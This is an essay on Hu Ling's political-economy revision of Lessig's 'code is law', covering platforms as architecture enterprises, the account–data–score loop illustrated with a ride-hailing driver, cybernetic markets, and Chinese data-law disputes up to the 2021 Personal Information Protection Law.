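# Hu Ling on Code as Control and Production, from Cyberspace to the Physical World

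## Lessig's "code is law" and Hu Ling's revision of it

"Code is law" summarises a theory that the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig developed in the late 1990s. It holds that the internet's software and hardware regulate what people do online, as statutes do elsewhere. Hu Ling (胡凌), a Chinese scholar of internet law, accepts this but considers it incomplete. In Hu's view, the code that restricts users also organises production by drawing their labour, goods and data into a space that a firm has built, and the firm profits from what happens there.

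Hu was born in 1982 in Shenyang, north-east China. RegHorizon's short biography, *Hu Ling*, lists a doctorate from Hong Kong University and five years as vice dean of the law school at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics; he is now an associate professor at Peking University. Two of his books came out in 2024, *Dynamics in Chinese Digital Commons* in English and *Digital Architecture and Law* (数字架构与法律) in Chinese. Peking University Law School describes his approach as political economy. He studies the internet as a way of producing things, and law as "superstructure", the Marxist term for institutions that rest on an economic base and must adjust when it changes. Hu (2024), in *相变* ("Phase Transformation"), applies the idea to property, arguing that rights in data or virtual goods arise once production has changed enough that somebody has reason to claim them, not because legal scholars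 recommend them.

### Lessig's four regulators

Lessig first developed his theory in reply to Judge Frank Easterbrook, who told internet lawyers at a conference in Chicago in the mid-1990s that there was no more a "law of cyberspace" than a law of the horse. In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) replied that people can learn something general from cyberspace, because it shows how much regulation comes from sources other than law. He counts four constraints on behaviour. Law works by the threat of punishment, social norms by the disapproval of other people, and the market by price. The fourth, architecture, is the physical world as people find it, including the parts that people made. For example, nobody can see through a wall, and a highway between two neighbourhoods keeps their residents apart. Online, the counterpart of architecture is code, which Lessig defines as the software and hardware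 that make cyberspace what it is.

All four constraints apply when a child tries to buy pornography in a shop. A statute forbids the sale, neighbours shun a shopkeeper who sells to children anyway, and the magazine costs money. The child also looks like a child. Lessig considers a disguise of a false moustache and stilts, but finds it expensive and hard to walk in. The statute and the norm both depend on the child's age being visible, since a seller who could not tell a buyer's age could obey neither. On the web of 1999, the requests a site received all looked alike. This difference in design would deprive the statute of most of its force, even if legislators left it unchanged.

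Code also differs from law in its timing. Prosecutors act after an offence, as do members of a discussion group who rebuke someone for breaking its customs. A password works beforehand by keeping out anyone who lacks it, so there is no offence to punish. Chun (2006), in *Controlling Code*, thought this difference large enough to reject the slogan "code is law" altogether. In Chun's view, code is better than law and is what lawyers had always dreamed of.

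Code can give copyright owners more control over a work than the law does. A bookseller might offer a lower price to a customer who promises to read the book only once, but could never check. Software can count the readings, and it can also block copying, lending and quotation. *What Larry Doesn't Get* (Post, 2000), a review of Lessig's 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, quotes Lessig's conclusion that once code protects a work, nothing obliges the owner to permit the fair use that copyright law allows, and the owner will permit it only if that is profitable.

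Lessig's title is a pun, which Hu (2018) explains to Chinese readers in a note in *论赛博空间的架构及其法律意蕴* ("On the Architecture of Cyberspace and Its Legal Significance"). "Code" means both a body of statutes and the text of a program. Legislators on the East Coast of the United States write statutes by democratic procedure, while programmers on the West Coast write software that nobody votes on. This difference raises what Hu considers the fundamental question in Lessig's book: who ultimately controls how an architecture is made and run?

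Hu credits the original insight to Joel Reidenberg rather than Lessig. Reidenberg, an American law professor, described how technology sets rules for information policy in his 1998 article *Lex Informatica*. Lessig also cites Reidenberg, in his case a 1996 article, among several works on "the law in code". Cohen (2022) reuses Reidenberg's phrase in *From Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution*, which criticizes legal scholars for mostly asking how law should respond to new technology and spending far less time on how the encounter changes legal institutions. Hu would probably agree with this criticism.

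### Three versions of the theory

Hu numbers the stages of the theory like software releases. Code 1.0 is Lessig's theory that code regulates. (Hu's numbering also places the second edition of Lessig's book, published in 2006 as *Code version 2.0*, under 1.0.) Code 2.0 is Hu's own addition, in which code still controls but also helps create value in the new economy. For example, a shopping site's ranking keeps its sellers in order and also generates the sales from which the site earns money.

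Code 3.0 combines the two. Hu argues that in the age of the mobile internet, a government that wants order and a company that wants revenue can both use one small mechanism, which he calls account–data–score, in which a system identifies a person, records what that person does, and rates the record. In his 2018 article on architecture, he then asks what designed environment fits this mechanism, and how far it extends once sensors and cameras have carried it beyond the screen. Lessig's readers could still tell online from offline by whether they were looking at a monitor, but Hu expects the architecture of cyberspace to eventually take in everything in the physical world.

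The change from 1.0 to 2.0 is also a change of political starting point. In *Digital Architecture and Law*, a review of Hu's 2024 book of the same name, Sharma calls Hu's second stage "Architecture 2.0." Sharma contrasts Lessig's liberal constitutionalism, which is concerned with citizens' rights, with Hu's historical materialism, which focuses on the companies that own the infrastructure. Lessig asks how the power to write code should be limited, while Hu asks what the owners of code gain from it and expects those gains to shape the law.

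### Hu's complaints against version 1.0

One complaint is that Lessig treats architecture as a metaphor and describes it as static, so readers picture a finished building. The word covers everything from the design of a single program to the protocols of the whole network, which have in common only that they constrain someone.

The part about metaphor is weak, since Hu himself introduces architecture as a metaphor that can be viewed from several angles. The part about rest is wrong if taken literally. Lessig was writing against people who thought the internet was ungovernable by nature. He replied that cyberspace "has no nature", since its design can evolve or governments can push it in a chosen direction. In the 1999 book he goes further and treats commerce as the main force of change. Firms that sell online need to know who is buying, so they build identification systems, which make users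 easier to regulate whether or not any government asked for them. Lessig (2006), in *Code version 2.0*, gives the fight over file-sharing as an example. The network copied files without regard to copyright, so the recording industry sued downloaders, sought new legislation, and worked on technical measures to change that feature. Lessig expected control to be exercised largely through the technologies of commerce, backed by law.

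A narrower version of the complaint holds. Lessig's diagram of his theory shows whoever is regulated as a circle, with four arrows pointing at it and none pointing out. The architecture can change over time, but for the user this changes only how much freedom is left. In Hu's account, users also produce posts, trips, sales and data, and the architecture grows by absorbing them.

Hu also objects that Lessig never says precisely what an architecture is. This is unfair to *The Law of the Horse*, which defines code in a long note and separates the basic internet protocols from the browsers, mail programs and operating systems above them, where Lessig expects the most sophisticated regulation to occur. But the definition covers only what code consists of, not how to tell where one firm's architecture stops and another's begins. Hu wants to know this because users can form reasonable expectations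 only if they can recognise the boundary.

Lessig could do without such a test because his favourite example had a clear boundary. America Online (AOL), then the best-known online service in the United States, could trace its members while they were in its own content area, and they left that area when they used AOL to reach the wider internet. An advertising network that follows people from site to site has no such boundary. Hu's complaint about definition is therefore right about boundaries, but wrong if he means that Lessig offered nothing.

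Hu's most serious criticism of version 1.0 is that it does not explain how an architecture grows, or how the firm that runs it intervenes in what people do inside it. His example of intervention is Didi, the Chinese ride-hailing company. Its app hides the passenger's journey from the driver, so that drivers cannot refuse a fare they dislike, and connects the two through virtual telephone numbers to prevent harassment. Both measures are rules of conduct in Lessig's sense, but they also increase the number of completed rides, from which Didi earns its money. Economists call such a company a platform, a market with two or more sides that subsidise one another. Hu finds that this explains the pattern of payments but not how the market is constructed, including why drivers, hosts and performers become orderly when no employer organises them. He therefore prefers the term "architecture enterprise"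 (架构企业) for a firm that builds and governs the space in which others trade and work.

Here, too, Lessig saw more than Hu gives him credit for. His pages on AOL, which Post quotes at length, describe how a company governs by design. Each member could have five screen names, and so five personas. No room held more than twenty-three people, so members could not gather in a crowd large enough to riot, while the owners could write to everyone at once. AOL could also record which files members downloaded and who their friends were. Lessig remarks that these data were extremely valuable and helped the company arrange its space to fit demand. His account, published in 1999, is very close to Hu's circuit of activity, data and redesign.

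Lessig does not build on the remark, however. He treats the data as part of AOL's "constitution", a matter of who has the power to watch, whereas Hu would ask who produced the value and who keeps it. Lessig is weaker still on growth, and Post also criticizes him on this point. Lessig expects that once software is written for profit, a few big firms will end up writing most of it. Post objects that Lessig treats this concentration as inevitable without explaining why, and doubts that it will happen. Hu, writing eighteen years later, thinks it has happened and tries to explain why. Firms gather resources into a setting where people can use them, which leads to more transactions and lets the firms draw further resources away from older industries. Hu's complaint about growth therefore stands, but the complaint about intervention stands only for its economic side.

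### Two other departures from Lessig

A Chinese reader could find social norms neglected in Lessig, as well as production. Lessig treated norms briefly, as the pressure of other people's expectations. In *重新发现社会规范* ("Rediscovering Social Norms"), the law professor Dai Xin (2019) starts from Lessig's four regulators and notes that lawyers who use the scheme study code and economists study the market, but norms get far less attention. Dai distinguishes three ways a norm can work: people feel ashamed to break it, others reward or punish them, or people learn from it what others are likely to do.

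Norms can also change what a law means in practice. China's rules on forbidden online content are very broad, and sites long enforced them with crude keyword filters. Users responded with homophones and code words, and Dai argues that by doing so they established a finer line between permitted and forbidden speech than the regulations did.

Dai's article appeared directly after one by Hu in the same journal. Hu (2019), in *从开放资源到基础服务* ("From Open Resources to Basic Services"), describes the platform as a process of production, not a fixed object. A footnote treats norms as something that business changes, noting that for-profit social networks have spread a culture of check-ins and "likes". Dai gives norms a more active role. Citing Hu's account of identity checks, tracking and scoring, Dai argues that this structure helps users' own norms become fuller and more stable. Such norms can also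 work against the company. Didi had designed its carpool service to encourage socialising, and shared passengers' personal information for that purpose. In 2018, after at least two serious attacks on passengers became public, outrage at the firm and attention from the transport authorities forced it to take the service down. A theory of production can explain why Didi wanted its customers to socialise, but is less able to explain why so many people found the design intolerable.

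Post objects to Lessig's argument on libertarian grounds. He accepts almost all of Lessig's description, agreeing that code regulates people and builds values into the places they use. But he rejects the inference that choosing among those values is therefore a matter for politics. He points out that English also constrains what its speakers can express and carries values in its grammar, yet nobody wants the government to plan it. The dispute arose over the Mail Abuse Prevention System, a private group that kept a list of internet providers it accused of fostering spam. Other providers could subscribe to the list and delete all mail to and from the providers on it. Lessig thought the group were vigilantes making policy for the network, while Post saw a decentralised process that any provider was free to ignore.

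Lessig and Post disagree over whether the individual or the political community should choose the architecture. Neither asks, in Hu's terms, who gains from what people do once they are inside it. Post's remedy, individual choice, protects users only while many architectures compete for them, and Hu disputes that they do. In 2000 Post could point to the rapid growth of new websites. By 2019 Hu was describing a Chinese market in which a few large platforms were gaining direct or indirect control of resources, data and basic services such as payment and delivery. Hu also values users' capacity to choose and calls for more of it, but he doubts that they exercise much of it now, because a user agreement offers the whole service or none of it and the great majority of people never read the terms.

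## Code as a means of production, and its reach into offline work and trade

Hu published two articles on digital architecture in 2018. One of them, *超越代码：从赛博空间到物理世界的控制/生产机制* ("Beyond Code: The Mechanism of Control/Production from Cyberspace to the Physical World"), treats control and production as one mechanism. Hu holds that the parts of a design that control people's behavior also create the value.

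### From fragments to a single process

Hu's argument begins with fragmentation, in which firms turn the means of production into data and divide them into ever smaller modules. A taxi company's fleet, for example, becomes a supply of single trips, and a newspaper becomes separate articles competing for a few seconds of attention. In his article on architecture, Hu quotes the *Communist Manifesto*'s line that all that is solid melts into air, and treats digital technology as a continuation of what Marx described. Small units let a firm use things once too scattered to be worth hiring, such as a private car that stands idle all afternoon. The firm also needs people with time to sell, and Hu notes that the sharing economies of China and the United States both drew on workers who had lost their jobs after the 2008 financial crisis.

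In a 2025 English-language article on digital markets, Hu argues that platforms first absorbed work that people could produce and consume in separate pieces, which is why one-to-one services moved online early. Law must also allow this move. In *Phase Transformation*, Hu says that old rules must first give way so that resources can leave an existing line of production cheaply.

Fragments are of little use until someone puts them back together, which Hu calls the "recombination of particles" (微粒重组). This happens in a "scene" (场景), a space designed for a particular activity, such as ordering a meal. Across the economy, the firm lets owners of scattered resources trade directly, learns their preferences, predicts what they will do next, and influences their choices with information or money. It does something similar to each individual, combining records of past behaviour into a profile and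 using it to suggest new connections. Hu therefore describes architecture as a place of activity, a way of producing and a way of computing all at once.

Hu's argument depends most on the next premise, that a match between buyer and seller is worth something only if the trade goes through. A driver who cancels or a seller who ships late spoils the product, so rules that prevent this help to make it. As evidence, Hu points to how large platforms spend money. Critics accuse them of simply dodging responsibility, but he replies that mature firms have replaced much of the cost of liability after an accident or a dispute with the cost of preventing one. They invest in smoother transactions, and therefore in the architecture.

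If this is right, control and production are a single process. Sharma finds the same conclusion in the 2024 book, where nudging people's conduct is the main way of generating profit. Sharma reads Hu as combining Marx's theory of how capital extracts a surplus from labour with the work of Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who studied how institutions discipline behaviour.

### Why "architecture enterprise"

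Hu speaks of architecture enterprises partly because the word "platform" suggests a flat surface, whereas Hu thinks that influence in cyberspace reaches people from every direction.

His more important reason is that platforms pair loose contracts with unusually tight management. Ride-hailing drivers and live-streaming hosts are not employees of the platform, yet it manages and monitors them far more closely than a traditional firm does its staff. People who post in a platform's public areas are not producing works for an employer either, and they get no share of the advertising revenue. Meanwhile, the state has given platforms duties that increasingly resemble those of traditional media gatekeepers.

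Unlike the economic theory of platforms, Hu's theory explains this combination. Loose contracts let the firm use other people's cars, time and writing without the cost of ownership or employment, and they let those resources keep moving. The firm still needs to impose order on strangers who owe it very little, and it does so through its architecture, hence the term "architecture enterprise".

### Account–data–score, with a driver

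Hu's formula describes three parts of a loop, which are easiest to see in a single job. The example here uses an invented driver, Chen. Only the hidden destination and the virtual telephone number come from Hu's description of Didi.

Chen first opens an account, giving her name, driving licence, number plate and bank details. The account lets the system identify her as the same driver from one day to the next, and the company can suspend it.

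Once she starts driving, her phone produces data on where she is, how quickly she accepts requests, how often she cancels, and what passengers think of her. The system combines these data into a score and uses it to select which requests to send her, so Chen's income next week depends on the score.

Now a request arrives without a destination. The trip is to the edge of the city, and Chen would refuse it if she knew, because she would probably have to drive back empty. She accepts. The app connects her to the passenger through a virtual number. When the passenger arrives, Didi takes its commission and adds the ride to Chen's record, which affects the next request.

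Hu uses the two Didi features to show that an architecture regulates users' dealings with each other as well as with the firm. Chen makes her choice without an order from a manager, but the company has already decided what she can know when she makes it.

The 2024 book has a longer list, which Sharma gives as accounts, data pools, algorithms and scoring. The two additions show how a record becomes a score, a step the shorter formula leaves out. The company can learn little about Chen from a forty-minute trip until it uses a pool of data and an algorithm to compare the trip with thousands of others on the same roads. The pool also makes her position weaker than the three-part formula suggests. Even if Chen could take a copy of her own record to a competitor, she could not take everyone else's, and her score means little without those records.

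### Beyond the screen

Chen already works offline, driving a car through a city. Her phone brings this work into the architecture by measuring it. Hu defines a scene broadly enough to include such work. A scene may be a virtual world on a screen, a physical place that a firm has rebuilt by covering it with sensors and cameras, one function of an app, or a whole sequence of steps. Early online services mostly broadcast information in one direction, but later ones try to reproduce more complicated interactions, and to capture and predict what people do in them. A shop whose cameras recognise its customers is a scene in the same sense as a shopping site, although the customers may not know that they have entered one.

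Food delivery companies can set the pace of work in streets and stairwells they do not own, because they know who each rider is and how long each delivery took. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published a report by Lai Youxuan, who had spent more than half a year on fieldwork among delivery riders. Lai described people riding faster and faster to meet the system's requirements, and worrying about bad reviews and their performance figures.

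Trade in goods also extends offline through the services that surround a sale, which Hu lists as payment, logistics, proof of identity, dispute resolution and finance. Public authorities once provided most of these, but platforms now build them privately because strangers will not trade without them. A shopping site might hold a buyer's money until the parcel arrives, then decide who is right if the buyer complains that it is empty. Hu grants that such services lower the cost of information and can increase social welfare, but they also make sellers depend more on the platform and less on other organisations. Some shopping platforms now order goods directly from sellers on strict conditions, which makes the seller much like a supplier to a single firm.

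Hu divides the information in these markets into what sellers and writers display, such as product pages and videos, and auxiliary information, which includes proof of identity, credit records and the data the platform uses for matching. Everyday trade produces auxiliary information as a by-product, and Hu regards it as a public good that a central organiser often collects better than a market would. Here, account–data–score operates across a whole market. The advantage of central collection also gives Hu a reason, apart from any firm's greed, to expect that scoring will tend to become centralised.

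### Cybernetic markets

Economists have long explained firms by the effort it takes to find suppliers and agree prices in a market. To avoid some of that effort, a company brings work inside and runs it by instruction. Hu's 2025 article applies this to platforms, which make searching and contracting so easy that work can move out of the firm and back into the market. But that market belongs to a company that directs much of what happens there. Hu calls this a "cybernetic market". The software's design gives it stable boundaries, and the platform can monitor the flow of information and resources inside them and intervene at any point. He contrasts it with the free market, where producers often have to work without knowing what buyers want.

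Platforms differ most clearly from ordinary markets in how sellers reach customers. A seller who cuts prices in an ordinary market can expect more trade, but one who gives goods away on a platform may still get no visitors, because the company decides which sellers its users see. Hu says that platforms allocate this traffic by coercion.

Hu distinguishes two types of cybernetic market by what people make in them, but grants that real companies often combine both. One type, the material labour platform, organises the sale of goods and offline services, including rides and deliveries. Much of this work is repetitive, so the platform can count it by the piece and replace one worker with another, or with a machine. It can also judge the work by a common standard, such as the number of sales or the share of good reviews. This makes prices and reputations easy to control. Drivers and sellers can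 do the same work elsewhere, however, so the companies take measures to keep them.

Immaterial labour platforms organise videos, live streams, online fiction and other content, much of which people provide for free. Scores work badly here because viewers have private or niche tastes, and no third party can grade entertainment the way it can grade a delivery. Popular performers can also use their followings, which the platform does not control, to resist it. The company therefore directs traffic to its most successful performers and tries to stop them from leaving, while it keeps bringing in newcomers to compete with them. It also tries to influence which subjects creators choose and what audiences like.

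Hu's brief closing remarks on AI mostly extend this account. He expects machines to take over some of the content that users now make, such as virtual idols, soundtracks and chat, and then to spread to driverless transport and unmanned logistics. AI also helps platforms analyse consumers, score them automatically, recognise their faces and change prices from moment to moment. The market would then largely run itself. Hu warns that consumers and workers could lose some of their freedom of choice and their right to be informed, but does not develop the point. He also observes that AI concentrates markets physically because it needs data centres, chips and electricity.

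These remarks are hard to reconcile with his two types. Earlier in the article, Hu says creative workers are harder to replace than manual ones, and that even the business of virtual performers still depends on real labour. But in the conclusion, virtual performers are his first example of what machines will produce. If machines can make content cheaply, a platform has less need to court its star performers, and Hu's distinction loses part of its basis. His point about ratings holds up better, because audiences will disagree about a song whether a person or a machine wrote it.

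### What "production" adds to "control"

One can describe much of this without the word "production". *From Organizational Control to Algorithmic Control* (2025), an article in a Chinese economics journal, presents digital labour mainly as a change in how firms control workers. Networks replace the chain of command, algorithms replace human appraisal, and workers' own participation replaces the rulebook. Control becomes more flexible and harder to see. A sceptic could say that Hu adds only the profit motive to these facts.

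Hu's theory explains more than an account of control alone in two respects. The first is why platforms control some things strictly and leave others alone. Hu's theory predicts that Didi will control whatever affects the number of completed rides and avoid ties to its drivers that would raise its costs, such as employment. If Didi cared only about obedience, it would have little reason to avoid employing them. The second is why methods of control differ between markets. A company that rates its couriers to two decimal places may flatter its best-known performers, because the two groups produce different things. An account of control alone can describe this difference but gives no particular reason to expect it.

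The weak point is the premise that steering creates value. Sometimes it only moves value from one person to another. Suppose the fare for Chen's trip is 20 yuan, the platform keeps 4, and the trip costs Chen 25 yuan in fuel and time, including the empty drive back.

| | The ride is worth 40 yuan to the passenger | The ride is worth 22 yuan to the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's gain | +20 | +2 |
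| Chen's gain | −9 | −9 |
| Platform's gain | +4 | +4 |
| Total | +15 | −3 |

Chen would refuse in both cases if the destination were visible. Hiding it creates 15 yuan of value in the first case, although Chen pays for part of it, and destroys 3 yuan in the second. The platform earns 4 yuan either way, so its revenue is no guide to whether the design has produced anything. Hu comes close to this point in 2025, when he says that platforms increase efficiency while reducing what both producers and consumers gain from a trade. But the term "production" covers both cases, and a theory about who creates value and who keeps it needs to distinguish them.

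The claim that control and production are one process is also too strong for some kinds of control. A site may filter forbidden words only because a regulator requires it. If that filter counts as production because it keeps the site in business, then so does every rule that any company follows. Hu is more careful when he describes Code 3.0, where he treats political control and commercial production as two purposes that share a mechanism. The evidence supports that version much better.

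The mode of production Hu describes is new more for how platforms steer work than for its loose employment. *數字化與中國用工關係的演變趨勢* ("Digitalisation and the Evolution of Employment Relations in China"), an April 2025 article in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, points out that flexible work was common before industrial mass production. It reports the view that platforms merely revive the old system in which merchants gave out work to people in their homes. The contracts are similar, but those merchants saw the finished cloth and not the weaving, whereas Didi can follow a trip while it happens.

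### The workers' side

Sharma objects that the theory leaves out what workers do for themselves, arguing that they show considerable agency in making a living on the platforms and plausibly keep the companies in check. Hu examines how the architecture affects the workers at the bottom but does not ask how they might influence it.

Sharma offers no examples, but Hu's later article does. Drivers move between platforms, and performers with their own followings resist the company that hosts them. Chen could also phone the passenger through the virtual number, ask where the trip is going, and cancel if she dislikes the answer. Didi could respond by lowering her score for cancelling, and drivers would then look for another way around the rules. Hu's theory can account for this contest because it describes an architecture that a firm keeps adjusting. But here the drivers would be one cause of the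 adjustment, whereas Hu mostly treats them as a resource that the firm organizes.

Hu's choice of subject may be part of the explanation. He remarks in 2018 that the law of cyberspace looks entirely different depending on whether users are seen as consumers or as workers, and that for lack of space he will mainly discuss consumers. Consumers who dislike an architecture can complain or leave, but workers have sometimes also been able to organise. The *Twenty-First Century* article lists organised labour movements among the three conditions that produced standard employment and its protections, along with stable cooperation and workers' subordinate position. Account–data–score identifies and rates people individually, and it gives Hu no obvious way to describe what drivers might achieve together.

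## Where an architecture ends and what its users may change

Once sensors and cameras extend an architecture beyond the screen, consumers may enter it without noticing. Hu's 2018 article on architecture therefore treats the boundary as the central legal question. People cannot refuse or leave an architecture they don't know is there, and a court cannot weigh a firm's property against a customer's rights until it knows how far the firm's space extends. At the time, Hu thought the default boundary favoured the firms. Users had to tolerate tracking and targeted advertising inside the architecture, could not fully erase their data even by closing their accounts, and had to respect the firm's property in devices as well as servers.

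Hu returns to the fading distinction between real and virtual in *メタバース規制に関する中国のアプローチ* ("China's Approach to Regulating the Metaverse", 2023). He regards the metaverse, an imagined shared virtual world, as the cyberspace of the 1980s under a new name, since it still runs on the existing internet. Its promoters argue that such a space is too special for ordinary rules. Hu replies that its design looks neutral but remains under its founders' control, and that the promoters' argument hides this power.

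### Five dimensions

To find the boundary, Hu divides architecture along two dimensions. The horizontal one consists of the scenes people pass through as they switch between apps. The vertical one consists of layers, from the user's device down to the servers and protocols that make the service work. Someone who closes a delivery app and opens a map has changed scenes but may still be using the same account and operating system, so leaving a scene is easier than leaving an architecture.

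Hu derives three further dimensions from these two: network, black box and infrastructure. He treats the three as connected, and his examples suggest what they cover. An advertising network joins websites that look separate to a visitor. A black box is an architecture whose workings outsiders cannot see, and Hu connects this worry with the rapid development of AI. Infrastructure provides basic functions that users have to accept as they are.

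People may see only some of an architecture's boundaries. Customers can see the walls of a shop, for example, but not that its camera is sending their pictures to an audience elsewhere.

### From fixed to redesignable

Hu then sorts architectures into four types by how much users can do to them. In all four, users start by accepting the basic functions and default settings.

| Type | What users may change | Information and responsibility |
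|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed infrastructure | Nothing | Users get operating instructions; technical details are a matter for regulators |
| 2. Fixed, but users can leave | Nothing | Users and their agents can get basic technical information and judge how the design affects them |
| 3. Adjustable with permission | Some functions and non-basic settings | Users answer for their own choices in certain cases |
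| 4. Adjustable without permission | Basic and non-basic settings, or even the whole design | The firm has more duties to assist and monitor |

Changing either of the fixed architectures would infringe the firm's property. The two differ in what users can learn and whether they can realistically leave, so the scale measures information as well as freedom to act.

Moving along the scale shifts only some of the responsibility from the firm to the user. People who choose among permitted settings answer for some of the results, but once users can override the defaults, Hu expects the firm to monitor more, at greater cost. If a phone maker lets owners install any software, for instance, it may have to deal with more malicious programs. This helps explain why firms prefer fixed designs. It is less clear from the scale why a maker should supervise an owner who has replaced the operating system entirely.

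The types are also partly legal categories. An engineer can tell whether an owner is able to delete an app, but a court or legislature decides whether the owner is allowed to delete it. Hu says different answers to his seven test cases would produce different architectures.

### Seven disputes

Hu finds that the law tends to protect the firm when a rule is built into the default settings. He gives three grounds for this: the legitimacy of the firm's business model, its ownership of what it has invested in, and rights under an earlier contract.

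Hu places three of the cases under business models. In the first, the Chinese search company Baidu tracked people across its advertising network using cookies, small files that let a website recognise a browser. Zhu Ye, a user, sued and won at first, but the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court reversed the decision in 2015. It held that the data did not identify Zhu personally, and that Baidu had told users about the practice and let them opt out, which is the kind of consent Hu criticises.

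The second case concerns whether the chat program QQ may choose advertisements by reading users' conversations. Hu cites a commentary on citizens' constitutional rights for it, not a court judgment.

In the third, a video site detects an ad blocker and refuses to play anything. The lawsuits Hu cites concern the related question of whether a company may distribute software that blocks a video site's advertisements. In one of them, a Beijing district court ruled in January 2018 against Tencent and for the maker of a browser with an ad-blocking function. That ruling does not fit the tendency Hu describes, but an appeal court reversed it that December, after his article had appeared. Hu also notes that some video sites get around blockers by replacing the advertisement at the start with one in the middle, which the blocker cannot remove.

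Hu uses property to explain two more cases. In 2015 the Shanghai consumer protection commission sued Samsung over apps preinstalled on its phones that ran up charges. Hu asks whether buyers can demand that the apps be removed, or may delete them themselves by "jailbreaking" the phone (breaking its software restrictions). The commission withdrew the suit after Samsung agreed to make changes, so the court never ruled. The other case concerns people who want to copy all their own posts from the social network Weibo with an outside tool such as the news app Toutiao. In August 2017 the press reported that Weibo intended to sue Toutiao for taking content unlawfully.

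The firm's investment is a strange reason for it to win either of these disputes, since the buyer paid for the phone and the author wrote the posts. Investing in the surrounding system gives the firm a claim to that system, but not obviously to everything inside it.

Hu's remaining ground is an earlier contract, which fits one of its two cases much better than the other. Shops used cameras made by the security company 360 to stream video of their customers online, and Hu asks whether the shops had to tell people who walked in. The shops had contracts with 360, but the customers did not. 360 closed the streaming service in December 2017 because of public anger, before any court had ruled on the question.

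The last case, permanent deletion, does involve a contract. A 2013 regulation required companies to stop collecting data when users left a service and to let them cancel their accounts. But Hu says officials made progress on cancellation only in 2017, without settling whether companies would permanently erase the data they already held or how anyone could check. Meanwhile, standard user agreements gave companies the permanent right to use whatever users had written.

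These examples only loosely support Hu's claim about default settings. Few of them ended in a judgment, and he chose them to show how uncertain the boundaries are, not to measure how often firms win. They better support his observation that disputes about what users can do tend to become disputes about whether those users agreed.

### Why longer notices do not help

Offline, people usually opt in, meaning that they learn what somebody proposes and then decide whether to take part. Hu argues that the internet reversed this with an opt-out rule, under which early internet companies used works without asking and let the owners object afterwards. The companies relied on "safe harbour" rules, which limit a site's liability for what its users upload if it removes infringing material after a complaint. Asking every owner first would have been very inefficient. The opt-out rule brought whole industries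 online, and some owners who left one platform eventually embraced the internet anyway.

Companies then treated their users in much the same way. They need people to keep writing posts and producing data about what they read and buy, so companies collect data by default and let users opt out. In Hu's view, the opt-out makes this arrangement look legitimate without interrupting production. He considered the right to delete, which should make opting out effective, far from working in practice.

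Companies tell people about their right to opt out in the user agreement. Hu points out that people can use the service without reading it, and takes this as a sign that the agreement's main purpose is not to obtain consent. He compares it to a notice the owner hung at the entrance. Whether lawyers call it a contract or a notice makes little difference, since a court can strike out an unfair term in either.

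Hu rejects the assumption behind the usual remedy, which is that consumers given more disclosure will weigh the costs and benefits rationally, and cites Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider's book on the failure of mandated disclosure. Agreements get longer and interrupt what people are doing, but users must still accept all the terms or none. They cannot tell what the terms mean for them, so they accept whatever they see. Ordinary language also cannot describe every part of an architecture, however long the document. Even a person who understands that a phone will track them cannot stop it if the phone has no setting to turn tracking off.

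Hu would therefore focus on what people can actually choose and operate within a particular scene. He still wants firms to disclose where their architecture ends, but when words cannot make this clear, he wants them to give users enough technical control instead.

### What disclosure can do if nobody reads it

The best defence of disclosure is that real consent depends on it. In *论个人信息处理中的个人同意* ("On Individual Consent in the Processing of Personal Information", 2021), the law professor Cheng Xiao argues that consent makes otherwise unlawful processing lawful. A company needs consent unless a statute provides another basis, and it cannot get real consent without telling people truthfully, accurately and completely what it will do with their information. A company that gives a false notice can therefore lose its legal basis, even if no customer opened the notice.

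Regulators can also use privacy policies. Duan Zhichao and Cai Kemeng (2020), in *2020 版《个人信息安全规范》重点解析*, a law firm's commentary on China's national specification for personal information, acknowledge that critics still find the policies long and obscure. But they say closer official scrutiny had made the policies more detailed, giving regulators strong evidence for checking what companies did. One competent official or journalist can read a policy on behalf of millions of people. Hu leaves room for this when he says users' agents could assess technical information for them.

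His criticism is therefore strong against relying on disclosure to help individuals protect themselves, but much weaker against using it to hold firms to account. His own remedy also needs disclosure, since a switch is not much use to people who don't know what it controls. People may also ignore a settings page as readily as they ignore a user agreement, in which case most would still have the default settings.

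Feng Kai, a comparative lawyer, would reform the opt-out mechanism rather than abandon it. In *个人信息"选择退出"机制的检视和反思* ("Examining the Opt-Out Mechanism for Personal Information"), Feng agrees that the mechanism shifts the burden onto individuals and weakens their control, but values the lower costs and freer flow of information it allows. Feng would permit it only under strict conditions, with complete notice and a right to object. These conditions address the complaint about hidden terms, but still rely on people to notice and act.

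### After the 2021 law

The *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2021) took effect on 1 November 2021. It kept notice and consent but added much of what Hu had found missing. Wang Qinghua (2022), in *个人信息权的体系化解释* ("A Systematic Interpretation of Personal Information Rights"), lists, among others, the rights to know, decide, consult, copy, correct, delete and transfer.

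The law also limits how far companies can make users choose between sharing all the data requested and losing the service. Article 16 forbids a company to refuse service because someone withholds or withdraws consent, unless the company needs the information to provide that service. The company behind a map app can therefore require a user's location, but would have trouble requiring access to the user's contacts. A 2019 draft of the national specification had already proposed to stop companies from bundling services to force users into sharing data, according to DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.

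Of Hu's seven cases, the shop cameras would change most clearly. Under Article 26, cameras in public places must be necessary for public security and have a prominent notice. The operator cannot use the pictures for any other purpose unless each person separately consents to that use. A shop that streamed its customers to attract business would break this rule even with a sign on the door. The rule protects people better than disclosure alone because it restricts the use of the pictures whether or not anybody reads the sign.

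Baidu's case would also be harder to make. Article 4 of the law covers any recorded information about an identified or identifiable person, except anonymised information. A company could still argue that a cookie identifies only a browser, but it would struggle to call a long record of someone's searches anonymous when it uses that record to single the person out for advertising.

QQ would need a legal basis for reading conversations, and could collect only the minimum necessary for its stated purpose, but the law does not ban personalised advertising. Article 24 requires companies that use automated marketing to offer people an option that ignores their personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. Draft guidelines from late 2021 would have made users opt in to personalisation, but the rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 required only an opt-out, according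 to Project Syndicate's interview *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More*. The law made it easier to opt out but left personalisation on by default, which is the reversed default Hu describes.

The right to deletion has changed more. The earlier Cybersecurity Law let people demand deletion when a company had broken the law or its agreement with them. Article 47 of the 2021 law also requires it when the company has achieved its purpose for using the data or stopped the service, or when the person withdraws consent. If deletion is technically difficult, the company may keep the data but may only store and protect them. A user who closes an account now has a much stronger claim to deletion, but still cannot inspect the company's servers to see what happened to the data.

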